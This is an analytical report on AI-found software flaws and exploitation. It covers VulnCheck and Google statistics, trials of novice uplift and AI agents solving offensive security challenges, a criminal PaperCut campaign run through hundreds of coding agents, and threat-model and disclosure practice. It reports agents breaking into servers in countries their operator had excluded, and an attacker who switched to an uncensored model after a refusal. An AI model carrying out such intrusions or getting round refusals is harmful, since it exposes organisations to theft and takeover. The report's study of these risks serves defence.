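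Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, has an even larger gap between discoveries and attacks. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. By VulnCheck's count, 126 of them had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one. The drop from 23,019 to 126 is weak evidence about how dangerous the findings are, because a finding is only a suspected flaw until someone confirms it, and Help Net Security has reported that nobody had checked most of the bugs Anthropic's model found. It is better to compare the one exploited flaw with the 126 published ones, which gives a rate of 0.8%. A single case is too few to distinguish that rate from 1.3%.

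### Did attackers get faster?

VulnCheck also reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The median covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used.

A drop of a third sounds as if attackers had become much quicker. VulnCheck's breakdown of the same flaws suggests a less dramatic change.

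| First evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

In both periods, about 38% of the flaws had come under attack by the end of the first month. The median fell mainly because old flaws made up a smaller share of the list. That could happen even if attackers were no faster, because there were many more new flaws to attack. VulnCheck reports that the number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be under attack grew by 10%.

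The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication has also stayed nearly constant. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck's figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. If attackers had been short of flaws, the large increase in new ones should have raised this number. They may have lacked time, or already had enough flaws that worked.

### Google's higher count

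Google reports a sharper rise in attacks. Its Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the analysis, attackers used 141 of the flaws Google tracked between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

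Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the average rose from 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11, partly because of a jump to 22 in August. Flaws that already had a fix must therefore have risen from about 2.5 a month to about seven. We would expect this pattern if attackers have become better at learning from fixes.

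Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and study published demonstrations of flaws, but the monthly counts cannot confirm this. Attackers were already quick to use some new flaws before the 2026 surge in discoveries. In December 2025, Amazon saw groups linked to China launch attacks using React2Shell, a flaw in the web software React, within hours of its publication.

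Google's clearest example of a machine-found flaw is in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found the flaw without human direction. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication, and five more were by the end of the first week. But Google describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

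Attackers have also used AI to develop exploits. CSO Online's *Google discovers weaponized zero-day exploits created with AI* (2026) reports that Google disclosed one case in May. A criminal group was planning large-scale use of a zero-day exploit that Google believed the group had developed with AI. It was the first such exploit Google had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Google says it may have prevented the mass attack by discovering the exploit, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*.

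In this case no maker had released a fix for the criminals to study, so even a defender who installs every update the day it comes out is exposed to this kind of attack.

### Few attacks, little warning

VulnCheck and Google partly count different flaws. VulnCheck lists 495 over six months, while Google lists 141 over eight months. A third of VulnCheck's entries are flaws in website content management software, many of them in WordPress add-ons. A rise in attacks on the flaws Google tracks could therefore affect VulnCheck's figures much less than Google's.

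The two accounts are also compatible because one mainly concerns how many flaws attackers use and the other how quickly they use them. Of every 1,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers used about six within a month, so an organisation that ignored a random new flaw would usually not be attacked through it. But organisations had only four days to fix the flaw in BeyondTrust's software before attackers began using it. That flaw probably falls under both accounts, since BeyondTrust's software is on VulnCheck's list of products that attackers reached through AI-found flaws.

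Attackers have little reason to use most flaws. Many are in software that few people run or that attackers cannot reach over the internet, and others give an attacker too little control to be worth the effort. AI-found flaws may be more attractive to attackers than average. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes much of the difference in risk to researchers pointing AI agents at critical software instead of scanning everything.

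Even published exploit code does not reliably mean an attack will follow. VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers but listed only about 420 of that year's flaws as under attack. AI had generated much of the new code, and some of it did not work.

Defenders therefore need to identify the few dangerous flaws quickly. VulnCheck cites a US government directive that recommends installing some fixes within as little as three days, depending on factors such as whether attacks have begun and whether the system is exposed to the internet. An organisation that installed fixes within three days would have been just in time for the BeyondTrust flaw, but too late for the first attacks on React2Shell. The first attempt to exploit the PHP flaw came before a fix was available.

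### What the counts leave out

These figures include almost no unpublished flaws. Only two of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed had no published CVE. More than 20,000 Glasswing findings have not become CVEs, and VulnCheck says more than 150 of them had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. If an attacker independently found one of these flaws, the break-in might never appear in the statistics for AI-found flaws. How often different teams find the same flaw therefore matters a great deal for disclosure. In the PHP case, at least four teams found the same one.

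It is also hard to say which flaws AI found. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, credits an OpenAI model with finding the PHP flaw. Greig reports that a Calif researcher reported it to the developers, that Calif credits someone else with the original discovery, and that the flaw's history goes back to the 2024 audit. Each account may describe a real part of the work, but anyone compiling a list has to record the flaw as either AI-found or not.

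Google says public data undercount AI discoveries. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because researchers want credit for their findings, while criminals want to keep theirs secret. Defenders found and reported most of the 1,061 flaws, so the data cannot show how often attackers find flaws with AI and use them without telling anyone.

The counts also don't measure damage. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against 25 servers or 25,000, so the number of victims could rise or fall when the count increases from 10.5 to 18 flaws a month.

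Finally, attacks can take months to be discovered. VulnCheck dates an attack from the earliest evidence it has, which may be well after the first break-in. Its own decoy systems recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws, so it relies heavily on other organisations to report the rest. Amazon caught the October attempt on PHP because the attacker tried a decoy. If the attacker had tried only real websites, the first known attempt might have been dated to the day of the release. Because attacks can be discovered late, VulnCheck expects its count for flaws published in early 2026 to keep growing, and the 14 attacks on AI-found flaws are a minimum.

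## Can people without skill carry out these attacks?

In the first half of 2026, the number of published software flaws grew much faster than the number being exploited, possibly because few people could turn a flaw into a working attack. AI may remove that limit, even for people who never learn how the attack works.

An unskilled attacker can learn a method, copy someone else's code or delegate the job to an AI agent. An attacker who uses an agent may need no explanation, because the agent can read the technical notice and write the code.

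People with little skill were carrying out attacks long before AI. "Script kiddies" is a mocking name for people who know little about computers and run attack tools that others wrote. Schneier on Security contrasts them with the hacker group L0pht, seven of whose members told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Script kiddies had to wait for a skilled person to publish a tool, but an AI agent can write one on request.

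A chatbot can explain a method or write code, but the user has to run the code, report the result and decide what to try next. An agent does all of this itself. This probably explains much of the difference in results between studies of 2025 models used as chatbots and tests of agents in 2026.

### Novices with a chatbot or ready-made code

Few controlled studies have measured how much AI helps novices with security tasks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the main one, a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people, from novices to technically trained participants, tried to break into practice systems. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1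 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

Participants in the trial attempted three attacks, each made up of several linked steps. On the easiest, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The gains in completed attacks were generally not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that AI helped people finish.

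Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots taught them some basics, kept them motivated, or both. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either, and it is hard to interpret because AI may have changed which novices finished.

Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI got at least one, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Some of them might have done better with a model that never refused.

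In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested something closer to copying. They had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might try. In some attempts the novices had code written by an AI model, and in others they had only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71 steps.

Participants with the code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. But when the researchers compared the results task by task, they estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outperform one without it. The plausible range was 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value that would mean no difference. Ready-made code probably helped, but eight tasks were too few to show how reliably it does.

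Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who worked in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be chance, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, whatever help they have.

A large competition, however, gives reason to doubt that AI always helps beginners most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

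AI may also help people understand a program without helping them find its flaws. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a study of reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. Novices using AI understood programs about as well as experts. Looking for vulnerabilities was the worst use of AI, because false alarms reduced trust and performance.

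There are few security trials, so a biology trial is a useful comparison, though it cannot show how well novices would do at hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI users probably got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. RAND's novices likewise gained more at the start of an attack than at the end. But an agent can do nearly all the work of attacking a computer, while people in a laboratory have to do the work by hand.

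### Giving an agent the whole job

RAND later gave the same security challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including challenges that almost no participant had solved in eight hours with a chatbot. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

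Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but the researchers operated the agent themselves. To confirm it, they would have to give the agent to novices and count how many got it running, asked for the right thing and noticed when it was stuck. The practice systems also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, and at least one model saved time and money by building on what an earlier model had done to the target.

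Some evidence comes from a single beginner. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with no hacking experience used an AI agent framework to solve four of five contest challenges. Only one of the four human contestants in the comparison had solved the remaining challenge. However, the researcher had a background in systems engineering, so most people would start with less relevant knowledge.

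Criminals with very little skill have also had some success. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes research by the consulting firm NorForge on criminals using Cairn, a freely available agent that pursues whatever goal its user types in. The criminals had left their control pages open to the internet, so the researchers could read their instructions. Some were just a few words naming what to steal, and the agent found it.

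About 90% of the attacks failed. The criminals spent an average of $4.17 per target, or about $50 per successful break-in. Most of the flaws the agent found were basic mistakes that are easy to prevent, so these cases do not show that an unskilled person can break into a well-protected system. These cases also come from people careless enough to expose their own control pages, and more careful users may get different results.

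### The PaperCut campaign

A much larger case involved PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. Its maker published an advisory about two serious flaws on 27 August 2026. Four days later, an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker began using AI to develop an exploit for the flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that records attacks on its own decoy systems, reconstructed what happened next.

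| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator starts with an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the software |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The operator has full control of that organisation's domain |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts; agents enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
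| 1 September, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 servers entered |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign that GreyNoise lists |

A domain is the part of a network that manages an organisation's accounts and permissions, so someone who controls it can reach almost everything else. The first break-in came less than four hours after the work began. The operator ran hundreds of agents through Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

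By the end, the agents had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 named organisations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the victims, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities. The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the servers, but gained full control of the domain at only 12 organisations.

Those 12 can't be used to calculate a success rate for the final stage, because the operator did not always try to go further. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days to the operator's inaction. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes.

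Many attempts failed, though. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on working files the operator left in a public folder. One file sorted 291 failed targets by what went wrong. Security software blocked some of the tools, and GreyNoise saw a firewall from the internet company Cloudflare stop at least one attack. Ordinary protection could still defeat the agents, even though they were fast and could retry a failed target many times.

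The operator did not fully control the agents either. The instructions excluded 28 countries, but the agents broke into nine servers in South Africa and five in Brazil, both on the list. GreyNoise does not know why. Someone who hands hundreds of attacks to agents cannot check each one, and may attack targets they meant to avoid.

### How much skill did the operator have?

The operator was probably not a beginner. Since early July, GreyNoise had been tracking attacks from the same internet address against products from five other makers. The list of excluded countries came from earlier campaigns, and the operator had a large collection of public hacking tools. Leaving the folder public was careless, but skilled people also make mistakes like that.

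The files also show a person directing the work, since they refer to requests from a "user", who interrupted at least one long scan. Blackpoint Cyber found no sign that AI had chosen hundreds of targets and broken into them without human involvement. GreyNoise's researchers, quoted in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, said that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous and that a person appeared to have interrupted a handful of times. Both accounts can be right, because a person who steps in only a few times may still make the most important decisions.

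It is unclear whether the operator could have written the exploit alone. They did not need to be taught how, because the AI agents could work it out by comparing the fixed and unfixed versions of the software. When that exploit proved unreliable, the operator added one from a public hacking toolkit.

Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly saved labour and did not invent a new technique. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that one operator can attack hundreds of organisations within days, but weak evidence that a complete beginner could. It also provides little evidence about who finds flaws, since neither company credits AI with discovering the two PaperCut flaws.

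### What other attackers already knew

AI companies and security researchers have described other attackers who worked alone or in small groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on a French-speaking activist who used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist tracked 42 targets, gained internal access to at least 14, and stole data including party membership records. They also built a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement.

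Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but does not establish what this person could do before using AI. The person built a tool to find other people's exposed AI access keys and used a previously undocumented flaw to enter at least four websites. These results could reflect the model's ability, the person's experience or both.

Two members of another group in the same report were still students, but they were hardly beginners. Both were studying computer and communication engineering at a Chinese university, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

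Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they are a poor guide to the typical attacker. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* includes less impressive cases, taken from the records that AI tools leave on attackers' machines. It concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI.

One person in those records seemed to know little about programming but got a model to build a tool for flooding targets with internet traffic. They already appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. When the tool needed repairs, the model increasingly objected to helping, and the person could not fix it alone.

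A second attacker used AI to expand published exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in the web software React. Cisco Talos judged this person to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer, but more experienced at running break-ins. The code mislabelled flaws and had features that did not work as described, but one folder of its results still held 3,048 source files. Poor code can do damage if its user knows which systems to attack and what to take.

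*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) seems to contradict Cisco Talos. It gives risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of its variation.

The two studies measured different things. The risk score reflects how worrying the use of AI was but does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Cisco Talos looked at what attackers managed to build. So an unskilled person can ask for very dangerous help, get a high risk score and still fail.

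Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 6.5% of the accounts used AI to move through a network after breaking in. At least until March 2026, most attackers in this group used AI more to prepare attacks than to carry out the later stages.

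### Too many targets for too few attackers

Attackers had more easy targets than they could use even before AI agents existed. Sanabria's example is the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber. Two criminals had a programmer write a script to test leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They sorted the affected organisations by the popularity of their websites and attacked Uber. Before their arrest, they used only one other set of passwords, leaving 99.997% unused.

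A sceptic can argue that new exploits change little, because thieves with 100,000 working passwords do not need a machine to find them another way in. VulnCheck's count of new flaws that attackers use within a month has stayed nearly constant, which fits this argument. The sceptic can add that many successful operators already had experience, and that attacks often fail after the first break-in.

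But if attackers were short of time rather than targets, saving them time should lead to more attacks, even if AI never finds a new flaw. The number of break-ins is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the share of attempts that succeed. If a tool lets each attacker make 20 times as many attempts, the number of break-ins doubles even if the success rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

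The criminals using Cairn show why a high failure rate need not deter attackers. At $4.17 per target, $1,000 pays for about 240 attempts. About 20 of them succeed, which works out to $50 per break-in. An attacker profits if the average break-in brings in more than that, and doesn't need to understand why the other attempts failed.

Anthropic makes a similar economic argument. In the past, attackers were short of both working exploits and skilled people to use them. If AI reduces the labour each attack requires, more targets become worth attacking. A small organisation that was safe mainly because nobody had time to attack it would lose that protection.

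AI companies can make their own models refuse to help with attacks, but attackers can choose another model. Cisco Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the task with an uncensored one. Schneier on Security predicts that people will pass around models without safeguards, much as script kiddies passed around hacking tools.

Attackers who save labour on breaking in may not have enough people to use all the access they gain. The PaperCut operator got into hundreds of servers but left many of them alone, and Uber's attackers left most of the passwords they had unused. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and worked out how to make money from it. At least while people have to do that work, the number of break-ins could grow faster than the damage. Attackers can also hand their access to other criminals who have time to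 use it, though GreyNoise could not tell whether the PaperCut operator planned to do so.

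## How does the threat model change once anyone can be taught the attack?

A threat model that assumes the attacker is the person who found the attack becomes inaccurate once other people can learn it. Some of its assumptions no longer hold, though others still do. A defence that relies on one of the outdated assumptions can fail even if the system it protects hasn't changed.

### The finder and the learner in Go

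In Go, finding the attack and learning it required very different things.

| Line of the threat model | The team that found the attack | A person who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A research group | A Go player with game records, diagrams or a video |
| Skill | Machine learning, plus a Go expert to interpret the games | Enough Go to build the ring and count liberties |
| Computing | Thousands of processor-days | None |
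| Access to the target | A copy that would evaluate any position | An ordinary game |
| Attempts | About a million training games | Often one; more than 20 against a defended KataGo |
| Motive | Research | Curiosity, a higher rating |

The attacker skill listed in the threat model changes to a different kind, because a player who learns the attack needs no machine learning. People who have the method explained to them don't have to invent it, but they may still need years of practice to perform it, as players did with the Tetris crash.

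Several requirements also remain after an attack has been explained. A learner still has to reach the target, follow its rules and have any account it requires. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a standard from an association of security response teams, rates such requirements separately. One is a secret, such as a key, that the attacker must obtain for each new target. This kind of defence remains useful after the attack is published, because later attackers have to do the same work as the first.

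When an attack takes less effort, people with weaker motives will try it. Few people would spend thousands of processor-days to gain a few ranks on a Go server, but some will spend an evening studying the attack. Posters on the Go forums expected this kind of cheating. The car-theft trick that spread on TikTok likewise made car theft possible for people who would never have worked out the method themselves.

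### Adding up the wrong costs

In 2000 the makers of PGP, an email-encryption program, fixed a flaw that let an attacker alter someone's public key and then decrypt messages meant for that person. The president of the PGP business called the attack esoteric and thought people without specialised knowledge were unlikely to use it. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, a monthly newsletter, replied that one specialist could easily package the attack in a program that anyone could run. The company checked the 1.2 million keys on its server and found no sign of tampering, so the attack had apparently not spread. But the president had judged the danger by how much the first attacker needed to know, and people running such a program would need to know much less.

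Smartcard testers guard against this mistake by rating an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, tells them to award points each time for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, sample cards and equipment required. For the second rating, they assume a different person follows a step-by-step script left by the finder. The general method for certifying secure products, Common Criteria, does not separate finding an attack from repeating it.

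ENISA also distinguishes experts, who can devise or adapt an attack, from proficient attackers, who can follow a procedure. It allows testers to keep the expert rating when a procedure is public but very hard to carry out. This makes sense for exploits that people can understand in a minute but need long training to perform.

The testers then add the two ratings together, which hides some of what they have learned. In a hypothetical example, finding the attack on a card requires more than a month (5 points), an expert (5), information that only small teams at the manufacturer have (4) and specialised equipment (3). Repeating the attack adds no points, because anyone with the script can do it in under an hour without expertise or equipment. The total is 17. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists 16 to 20 points under this method as resistance to attackers of "basic" potential.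 The card gets that rating even though a layperson can break it once the script is public.

ENISA adds the ratings for finding and repeating an attack on the grounds that the two together make up the complete attack, but this is true only for the first attacker. In places, ENISA gives more weight to effort that must be repeated. For example, more than a month of work earns 8 points if every attacker has to do it and 5 if only the finder does. This helps when repetition is slow, but when repetition is easy, the whole score comes from the difficulty of finding the attack.

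Another widely used method, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, can go wrong in a different way. It estimates the likelihood of an attack by averaging eight scores, most of them on a scale from 1 to 9. The skill score runs from 1 for attackers with no technical skill to 9 for professional-level intruders, and the awareness score runs from 1 for a flaw nobody knows about to 9 for public knowledge. If an assessor replaces experts who have never heard of a flaw with novices who have read all about it, the skill score falls by eight points, the awareness score rises by eight, and the average stays the same.

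Publishing an explanation of an attack adds novices to the threat model, but assessors should still include experts, who can read the explanation too. OWASP's instruction to rate the worst-case group of attackers supports this, although OWASP acknowledges that people have argued for years about how much weight skill should have.

The motive score also needs care, because the reward people need depends on how much effort the attack takes. OWASP gives attackers 1 point if the reward is low and 9 if it is high. But professional thieves may ignore a flaw that exposes little worth stealing, while bored teenagers may still exploit it if the attack is easy.

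### Defences that stop only the finder

A cap on computing could have stopped the search for the Go attack, but it would not stop a person who already knows how to build the ring.

Keeping a system private also gives only partial protection. A company can make a search like the one against KataGo much harder by hiding its network and limiting queries. But Wang and colleagues warned that someone could learn an attack on an open system and use it against a closed one. Players have beaten the private program Fine Art with the cyclic attack.

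Practicing on an open system helps an attacker against a closed one only if both have the same weakness. StackRabbit's results, for instance, did not carry over to the original Tetris. A defender who relies on their system being different should therefore test whether the public attack works on it, since a different name or maker is weak evidence that it lacks the weakness.

Rules against automated play do not stop a person who has learned the attack. A Go server can look for accounts that get their moves from a program, but someone playing from memory uses no software and does not break a ban on computer assistance. Puzzles that keep bots off a website also do not stop an attack that people can type by hand.

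Limits on attempts still help when an exploit is unreliable. A limit of three games a day would have stretched Pelrine's 20-odd attempts against a defended KataGo to a week. The same limit would hardly have mattered against the undefended bot, which Pelrine nearly always beat.

Copying and delegation change other parts of the threat model. A filter may recognise a copied text or file. Delegation makes computing and access relevant again, because the user has to pay for an agent and find a model willing to do the work. Providers can therefore still obstruct a delegated attack, but not one that a person carries out from memory.

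### Counting exposure in person-days

To compare a flaw that ten people can use with one that a thousand people can use, defenders need to count both the attackers and the time they have. A simple measure multiplies the number of people able to attack on a given day by the share of systems still unfixed, and then adds up the days:

exposure = sum over all days of (people able to attack × share of systems unfixed)

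The unit, a person-day, is one person who can attack for one day while every system is unfixed. If half of the systems have the fix, the same person adds half a person-day each day.

The measure is a simple version of what Schneier called the window of exposure, which grows with the number of people who can use a flaw and the time makers and owners take to fix it. Schneier described the goal as shrinking the area under the curve. Defenders can lower the curve by limiting what attackers know, or shorten it by fixing systems sooner.

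Suppose owners fix half of the remaining unfixed systems every 30 days. Half are still unfixed after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90. On average, a system stays unfixed for about 43 days (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). All the numbers in this table are invented.

| People able to attack | Total exposure |
|---|---|
| Ten throughout | About 430 person-days |
| 1,000 from the first day | About 43,000 |
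| Ten, rising to 1,000 on day 30 | About 22,000 |
| Ten, rising to 1,000 on day 60 | About 11,000 |
| Ten, rising to 1,000 on day 90 | About 5,800 |

When the method spreads on day 60, the first 60 days account for only about 320 of the 11,000 person-days. The other 10,800 or so come later because, although three-quarters of the systems are already safe by then, the number of attackers increases a hundredfold.

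Each extra 30 days of delay cuts the total roughly in half, but only because owners are fixing systems in the meantime. If owners don't start until the method becomes public on day 60, the ten people add 600 person-days before then and the thousand add the full 43,000 afterward. The total is slightly higher than if everyone had known the method and owners had started fixing on the first day.

Time spent preparing a fix also counts as progress. If a maker needs 60 days to write one, 1,000 capable attackers would add 60,000 person-days before any owner could install it, while ten would add only 600. PHP's developers spent their 67 days preparing a fix.

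Real curves are less tidy. *Windows of Vulnerability* describes a pattern in which break-ins speed up as news of a flaw spreads and decline only slowly after a fix. Systems that never get the fix can make up most of the total. If one system in ten never gets it, 1,000 people add 100 person-days every day, or 36,500 a year.

AI agents may also remove the quiet period that a delay is meant to provide. In Schneier's account from 2000, the number of capable attackers shoots up when an easy attack tool appears, some time after the public announcement. The PaperCut operator made a first break-in within four hours of reading the maker's advisory. If many people can do that, the jump to 1,000 comes almost as soon as anyone publishes the details, and perhaps as soon as the maker releases the fix.

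### When the sum never ends

The measure counts people who could attack, many of whom never will. Knowledge of an attack may also spread less widely than defenders fear. ENISA calls its assumption that finders share everything a worst case, since rival criminal groups have good reason to keep a profitable attack to themselves.

The measure also treats all targets alike, whether the last 5% of unfixed systems are abandoned hobby sites or hospitals. It counts the PaperCut operator as one person, even though that operator ran hundreds of agents, so for delegated attacks it would be better to count the attempts attackers can afford. Person-days are therefore more useful for comparing two plans for the same flaw than for ranking different flaws.

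If nobody can fix a flaw, exposure keeps growing for as long as people use the system. Ten people who know the attack add 3,650 person-days a year, and 1,000 add 365,000. Secrecy slows this growth but doesn't stop it. KataGo's weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones is a partial example, because training has made the attack fail more often without removing the weakness.

Defenders then have to notice attacks and limit what each one achieves. ENISA compares two smartcards. One holds only its own key, which the operator cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The other holds a key shared by the whole system, so an attack on it may still be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Giving each card its own key limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

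An alarm helps only if someone acts on it before the damage is done. Schneier, whose company sold attack monitoring, put too much faith in detection when he argued that an alarm able to spot any attack in progress could close the window of exposure completely. In the PaperCut campaign, agents took full control of an organisation's domain in as little as five minutes. Against attacks that fast, the response has to be automatic, or the system has to limit in advance what a single break-in can reach.

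### Kerckhoffs's principle

A security engineer might reply that a competent threat model would have assumed all this from the start. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should rely only on the secrecy of its key, so that the system could be "stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", in the translation quoted in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026). On this view, defenders should always assume that attackers know the flaw, so teaching it to more people changes nothing important.

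Once someone has found a flaw, assuming that attackers know about it is good advice, because defenders rarely know who else has found it. At least four teams found the same flaw in PHP, for example. FIRST tells analysts to score severity as if the attacker had "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability", and to ignore how anyone found it. The advice works best for ciphers, because replacing a lost key is much easier than fixing a flaw in every copy of a program.

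Park and Park's model also supports openness. In it, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers generally gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to make the extra effort, while well-meaning hackers tend to choose open systems. With enough hackers, the first person to find a system's flaw is more likely to exploit it if the system is closed.

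The result depends on at least some well-meaning hackers being able to examine open systems for free. More importantly for teachable exploits, a flaw in the model is safely handled if a well-meaning hacker finds it first. The Go researchers were well-meaning and found the attack first, but people used their explanation to beat programs that still had the flaw. Park and Park's argument is a reason to let outsiders examine a system, but it does not show what happens after they explain what they found.

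Kerckhoffs's principle concerns knowledge of a system's design, which is different from knowledge of its flaws. Anyone could study KataGo, for example, but that alone was not enough to reveal the cyclic attack. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) objects that modern cryptography treats the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who will discover every attack that exists. Real attackers have to work out an attack, which can be hard even when carrying it out is easy. Machine search makes that difficulty a less dependable defence than it was in 2011. But defenders who assume that attackers know every flaw still don't know which one to fix.

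Many real defences have relied on people not knowing a trick. Pavlovic gives the example of a child-proof lock, which usually has no key and works only until the child learns how to open it. Every DVD had to carry the key that unlocked it, so its copy protection depended on most buyers not knowing where to look. The encryption was also so weak that a computer fast enough to play DVDs could find the key by trial and error within 18 seconds. Researchers had published that attack before a convenient copying tool appeared, but it seemed too obscure for everyday use. Once people had the tool, the organisation behind the protection sued those who wrote and distributed it, and the case was dismissed in 2004.

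The design of the DVD system was broken from the day it went on sale, as a strict follower of Kerckhoffs would say. That does not explain why the protection held back ordinary buyers for a while, or why a convenient tool did more harm to it than a published attack had.

FIRST's standard accommodates both views. Its severity score assumes a fully informed attacker, but an organisation can lower the final score if it knows of no attacks, no public exploit code and no tools that make an attack easier. FIRST's reason is that easy-to-use code or instructions bring in unskilled attackers. If the organisation has no information about these threats, the score defaults to the worst case. An organisation with hundreds of known flaws needs this adjustment because treating every flaw as common knowledge would leave it with one fewer way to decide which to fix first.

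## When should a machine-found software flaw be made public, and in how much detail?

Most organisations that search for software flaws on a large scale use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after an agreed time or once a fix is out. *SoK* (2026), a review of what AI models can do in vulnerability research, points out that this practice is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the maker fixes it. In 2026, several maintainers of widely used software stopped assuming this.

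### From private report to public notice

In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for software makers, with the National Security Agency and partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Under the guide, the maker first publishes a policy explaining where researchers should send reports and promising not to take legal action against them for good-faith work. A researcher who finds a flaw then sends a summary, ideally with a small proof of concept.

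The maker should reply within a few working days, then check the report and judge how serious the flaw is. Its developers write a fix, look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product, and let the researcher confirm that the fix works. The maker then releases the fix with a public notice and a CVE identifier. Many researchers publish their own technical account later.

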